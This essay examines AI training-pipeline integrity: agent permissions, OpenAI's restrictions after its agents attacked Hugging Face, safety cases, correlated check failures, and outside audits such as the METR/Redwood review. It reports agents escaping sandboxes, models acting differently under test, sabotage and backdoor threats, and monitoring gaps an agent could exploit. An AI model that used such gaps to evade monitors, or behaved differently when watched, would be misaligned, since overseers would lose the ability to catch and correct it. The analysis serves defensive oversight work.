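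Some safeguards used for people don't work for AI agents. A company can't threaten an agent with prosecution. Agents also don't fail independently, because many are copies of the same model. If 30,000 employees each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious, about three would be. With 30,000 copies of one model and the same odds, most likely none would be malicious, but all 30,000 could be. That would include any copies that reviewed the others' work, so approval by a second copy shouldn't count as approval by a second person.

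Each agent should have its own identity and temporary credentials, so the logs separate its actions from those of the employee who started it. An agent that helps train a model shouldn't have write access to that model's tests or results. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies report how much computing power agents can use without approval and what access they have to training runs and evaluations. They warn that companywide averages can hide a line of research in which agents lead every task.

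People still make the major decisions about releases, according to Pistillo and colleagues, but it isn't clear which decisions companies would refuse to delegate. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but hasn't specified which. Companies also face commercial pressure to delegate more. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without that waiting, the same work could take a fifth of the time.

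Human approval is also a weak safeguard if people accept whatever an agent recommends. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, participants chose the option their agent had secretly been told to favour. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen that option anyway, but it still suggests that a person's approval may reflect an agent's decision.

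A company could test the people who approve agents' proposals by having agents submit deliberately flawed ones and counting how many the approvers reject. It would need many flawed proposals, because even if approvers rejected all of 20, their true rate of approving such proposals could still be as high as 14%. Approvers who suspect a test may also be more careful than usual. Pistillo and colleagues found no public test of this kind for people who review agents' work.

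### OpenAI's August 2026 restrictions

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI restricted what models could reach from its research systems. It first paused the use of frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then restored a more limited way to run code and reviewed each workload separately.

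The new rules require stronger sandboxes for code that a model writes, and for software that a model's output might compromise. OpenAI also separated risky workloads from the internet, so that breaking into one workload or supporting service shouldn't be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, since an agent could escape through a service that has wider access than the agent does.

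OpenAI also reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that someone holds all the time rather than only for a particular task. Suppose an engineer needs to change checkpoints for two hours a week. Granting access only for those hours would cut the time in which a thief could use the engineer's stolen credentials to change checkpoints from the whole week to about 1% of it. Temporary access does less to stop an insider, who can wait for a legitimate task or invent one.

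Because of the restrictions, a significant number of workloads were still paused in mid-August, waiting for staff to move them to the new environments. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work. The strictest rules applied to Astra and to all cyber-related work. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and that this was the first time it had paused any AI development over safety concerns.

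The September incident, in which a model in training reached the internet, shows that the isolation still had gaps. A person reviewed the alert quickly, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the run.

Most of these measures limit what a model can reach outside its workload. They give less protection against an agent whose job already allows it to edit training code or data, because it could tamper with them without leaving its workload. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Those models would need access to the security controls, so the company would have to limit and check their permissions at least as carefully as an administrator's.

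## Safety cases and outside auditors

Each check on a model relies on something it doesn't verify, and a developer that has run many checks still has to decide whether together they justify release. A safety case is a written account of that reasoning, in which the developer states its claims, evidence and assumptions so that other people can look for weak points.

### A safety case for a release

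Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems now use them too. A typical case has these parts:

- a top claim about a particular system in a particular setting
- sub-claims that would together make the top claim true
- evidence for each sub-claim
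- an argument that explains why the evidence supports the sub-claims, and why they support the top claim
- assumptions that the argument needs
- reasons for doubt, which are ways a sub-claim could be false despite the evidence

Suppose a developer wants to argue that model M, as served on its website, is fit for public release and that nobody tampered with its pipeline. A short safety case might look like this.

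| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Does any evidence cover the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M behaves acceptably | 3,000 clean safety tests and a week of expert testing | Real requests resemble the tests, and M acts the same when nobody is testing it | Partly, but not for a secret trigger |
| The served model is the tested model | Matching digests and a comparison with a reference copy | The two copies don't share a fault | Partly, if they use different chips and compilers |
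| The developer built M as recorded | Signed records of every stage, and 100 repeated training segments | Nobody altered a segment outside the sample | No |
| The recorded inputs were sound | Source records, filters, and samples of the data | No poison looks like ordinary text | No |
| Nobody could change both M and the evidence | Separate teams, write-once logs and split signing keys | The executives above those teams are honest | No |

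The argument joins these sub-claims in three steps. Nobody could falsify the evidence, so the records are genuine. The records show that M came from sound inputs through known steps, so nobody tampered with it. The served model is the one the developer tested, so the good test results apply to what users get.

A reviewer could object that a few hundred poisoned documents might have given M a backdoor that no test would trigger. The developer could answer by scanning the weights for triggers, but existing scanners miss some backdoors, so this doubt would stay in the safety case.

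The half of the top claim that concerns tampering depends on the three assumptions marked "No". An honest developer would have to weaken that half to something it could defend, such as "we found no sign of tampering, and these are the kinds we would probably have missed".

The top claim is also less certain than any of its parts. If the developer is 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims, and they are independent, its confidence that all five are true is

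0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

Without independence, it could be anywhere from 75% to 95%.

A safety case can also go out of date. A new compiler version, for example, would require repeating M's comparison with the reference copy. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI already does something similar for legal purposes. When it accepts a model's remaining risks, it records its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold.

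### Checks that fail together

Developers often respond to doubts about one check by adding another. OpenAI describes its protections as layered so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. This works well if the layers fail for different reasons.

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of compromises. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss the same one is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

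Now suppose that in 5% of cases a shared cause disables all three, and that they are independent in the other 95%. The chance that they all miss becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 5.1%

That is about 51 times as high. These figures are hypothetical, but they show how little it can help to add more checks.

| Number of checks | Missed if independent | Missed with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
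| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.01% |

A fourth check barely changes the result. Halving the frequency of the shared cause, with three checks, would bring it down to about 2.6%.

Testing each check separately wouldn't show how often the checks fail together. Three checks that each miss 10% of compromises overall would together miss about 1 in 1,000 if they fail independently, but about 51 in 1,000 with the shared cause in the table. To measure the combined rate, the developer has to plant the same compromises in front of all three checks and count how many get past all of them. The result could still be too low, because a dishonest administrator is unlikely to act dishonestly during the test.

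Several shared causes are plausible in a training pipeline.

- One administrator can alter the weights, the stored test results and the logs.
- The same AI model filters the data, reviews the training code and grades the tests, so a single blind spot weakens all three.
- The digest checker, the evaluation software and the reference copy all run on the same compromised operating system.
- A launch deadline leads every team to look less carefully in the same week.
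- The model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in all of them.

The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test makes a model look better than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that some models often reason about what a test is for, and that these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. So recognising a test doesn't always flatter a model. Models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in use, so the test was still useful for comparing them. But OpenAI says that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next. A set of tests could therefore suddenly lose much of its value when a new model arrives.

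### Anthropic's 2024 sketches

In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The same year, Anthropic published three sketches of such an explanation for a model much more capable than those that existed then. Anthropic assumed that the developers could no longer rule out the model's ability to cause a catastrophe or deceive its testers.

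Anthropic considered three threats. The model might sabotage the company's work, for instance by secretly adding vulnerabilities to software. It might hide its abilities or motives until after release. If the company used it to score tests or monitor other models, it might let an unsafe model through, possibly a version of itself. These threats make a safety case hard to write because the model could interfere with the tests that supply the evidence.

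One sketch relies on features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that researchers can link to ideas such as deception. The hypothetical developers claim that the model can't carry out sabotage without activating a feature they monitor. They support this claim by building several deliberately misaligned models and checking that the monitored features activate every time those models misbehave. They also run a contest in which one team tries to get past the safeguards and another tries to stop it.

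Anthropic thought none of the three sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage. All the experimental results in them were imaginary and optimistic. A complete safety case could be hundreds of pages long.

The sketches also assumed, as a general precaution, that developers would not train a model against any measurement that their safety case needed. By 2026, however, both Anthropic and OpenAI had found that some of their graders could read models' reasoning. A safety case written before those discoveries could have listed the precaution as satisfied, and readers could not have told from the document that this was wrong.

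### The criticism from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method behind it. Their main complaint is that much of the AI literature argues for a model's safety after it is built, on the grounds that its developer tested it and found nothing seriously wrong. Aircraft makers also test their products, but they mainly argue that an aircraft is safe because of the decisions they made while designing and building it.

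Feakins and colleagues also find weak arguments in some published examples. One example supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack with test evidence alone, without explaining why that evidence is enough. They object to writing separate cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. They also disagree with a suggestion that a company's safety culture matters only for less capable systems, because they think it matters more as systems become more powerful and harder to understand.

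They want developers to start much earlier. Before training, a company would list the ways its system could cause harm, assess each one, decide how much risk is acceptable and change its plans to match, for example by altering the pretraining data. It would then keep the case up to date until it retired the model. They warn that a document written only at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company already meant to do. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has made a related criticism. He thinks safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence.

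The argument about timing seems right for pipeline integrity. Nobody can compute a trustworthy digest of last year's dataset if someone may have edited it since, or repeat a training segment whose checkpoint no longer exists, so the developer of model M would have needed to plan its safety case before the first training step.

The comparison with aircraft is less helpful for a model's behaviour. Engineers can often use physics to explain why a wing will hold, but nobody can yet use a model's data and code to predict its behaviour in the same way. Careful development is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a language model than for a wing, and developers have to rely more on tests.

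### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI moved partway towards producing safety cases earlier. It proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

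The documents would cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how sandboxes contain the model, and how monitors would detect misbehaviour. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜, describes the procedure around them.

1. *Write the case.* The training team sets out its evidence and arguments.
2. *Attack it.* Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
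3. *Review it.* Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, read the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. *Keep it open to challenge.* Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is valid.
5. *Stop if it fails.* If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

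The dissent report is probably the most valuable part, because it makes disagreeing someone's job. The individual vetoes also help, since one doubtful executive doesn't have to persuade the others. But all these people work for OpenAI, so the procedure offers little protection if the company's leadership is the problem.

OpenAI wrote the guidelines mainly to address misbehaving models, though some measures would also hinder a human attacker. The company recommends automated and manual reviews of training datasets. According to the Indian Express, it also wants records of agents' actions kept in storage that nobody can later edit, and graders to have no access to a model's reasoning. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not pretraining or compilation.

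A skeptic might still want to see one of the safety cases OpenAI now uses and know how often a dissent report has stopped a run.

### The METR and Redwood Research review

Any outsider can query a released model, and can test its weights if they are public. To check how a developer built its model, an auditor needs the training code, data, records and some checkpoints, and preferably interviews with the people who did the work.

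The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff or others accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

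The researchers wanted to know how much of the activity of OpenAI's AI agents was covered by the company's monitoring system, and whether an agent could evade it. They found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let an agent keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored, and another might have let coding agents exceed their restrictions. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, some settings could also switch off monitoring for new agents. The researchers estimated that as much as a quarter of the relevant internal traffic may not have been eligible for monitoring.

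That last figure matters a good deal for a safety case. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the misbehaviour it sees, but a quarter of all misbehaviour happens where it can't look. It then catches only

0.75 × 0.9 ≈ 68%

An agent that knew where the gaps were could do all its misbehaving there, and the monitor would catch none of it.

OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research had not verified the fixes. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system during the review, and the researchers assessed it only as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI now says it monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. If so, it has closed much of the gap, but the only public evidence is the company's own statement.

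Outsiders know fairly little about the review. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The researchers could not independently disclose what the company had removed, though they expect future reviews to be more transparent.

Still, the review is good evidence that outside inspection can work. In three weeks, two people found several flaws that OpenAI either hadn't found or hadn't fixed. But the review covered agent monitoring, so it provides little evidence about whether anyone had tampered with a model's data or weights.

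### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works temporarily inside a company with access to its internal systems. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Later that month OpenAI published principles for outside assessment. *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, lists four subjects for assessors: safety cases, important safeguards, tests of dangerous abilities and misalignment, and serious incidents. Assessors of a safety case would ask whether the evidence supports the company's claims and whether the company kept to its stated conditions at every stage. An auditor of model M would need to do something close to this.

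The agreements OpenAI signed in November are narrower. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi collects the terms for the four organisations involved.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; staff discussions need OpenAI's confirmation, or independent support, before publication |
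| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase; a second assessment depends on further agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Using models' internal activity to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

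METR can sample checkpoints and set its own priorities within the chosen training run. Apollo Research will examine training data and records to see whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any removal affects its conclusions.

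But the assessors have much less access than an employee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She says only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's researchers have to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

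Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it isn't neutral. The objection is still sound, because someone who had tampered with a model would want to choose which records auditors saw and which colleagues they met.

None of the four tasks involves looking for human tampering in the pipeline or, as thezvi notes, checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An auditor looking for tampering would want to choose training segments at random after the run, compare their digests with the log, and trace a sample of documents back to their sources. METR came closer to this in its own October proposal, which said evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee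 studying similar questions.

Outside auditors may also lack time. In the separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers had six days on site and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Auditors who rely on AI also risk failing for the same reason as the system they are auditing, especially if they use models from the company under audit.

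### Legal and voluntary duties

Most legal duties on frontier developers concern risk assessment and disclosure. Those that relate to pipeline integrity mainly cover security, and none of the arrangements below requires an outsider to inspect a whole training pipeline before release.

| Arrangement | Status | What it asks for on security | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025; signing the Code is voluntary | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and their physical infrastructure | The European Commission may examine a model but doesn't have to |
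| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published account of how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer | No routine audit |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Internal controls | Outside assessment of those controls, by agreement |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, comes closest to addressing training pipeline integrity because it mentions both changes to model weights and theft of them, by insiders or outsiders. But each developer writes the framework it has to follow, so a developer could protect its finished weights very well and still train on a dataset that a contractor had poisoned.

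Companies can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. The Code goes further than SB 53 on outside evaluation of models, but testing a model's abilities does not show who changed its training data. The Commission's power to request access, including to source code, could in principle support a real investigation of a pipeline, though the Commission would most likely use it after something had gone wrong.

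OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, shows how one company responds to both sets of rules. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower threshold than in OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. For unreleased weights, OpenAI lists encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and approval by more than one person. It also has outside SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which auditors examine whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. These auditors might well discover that an administrator had too much access, but they wouldn't detect 250 poisoned training documents.

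The White House accord covers auditors in more detail but is not legally binding. Six companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. ITPro reports that OpenAI presented its four November agreements as part of its commitment to independent assessment under the accord. Each company can apparently decide how much access it must give auditors to meet that commitment.

Common standards may make that harder. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI has since proposed that companies should have to show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold, the Greek site InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI did not specify who would enforce this. It also suggested basing the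 thresholds partly on perplexity and published its own models' results, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

A sensible first step for lawmakers would be to require developers to log digests of their data, code and checkpoints as they train, and to keep enough of the files for someone to repeat a sample of the work. Governments may take years to agree on who should inspect a training pipeline and what the inspector may see. If developers don't keep these records in the meantime, even an inspector with full legal powers will have nothing reliable to compare the model with.
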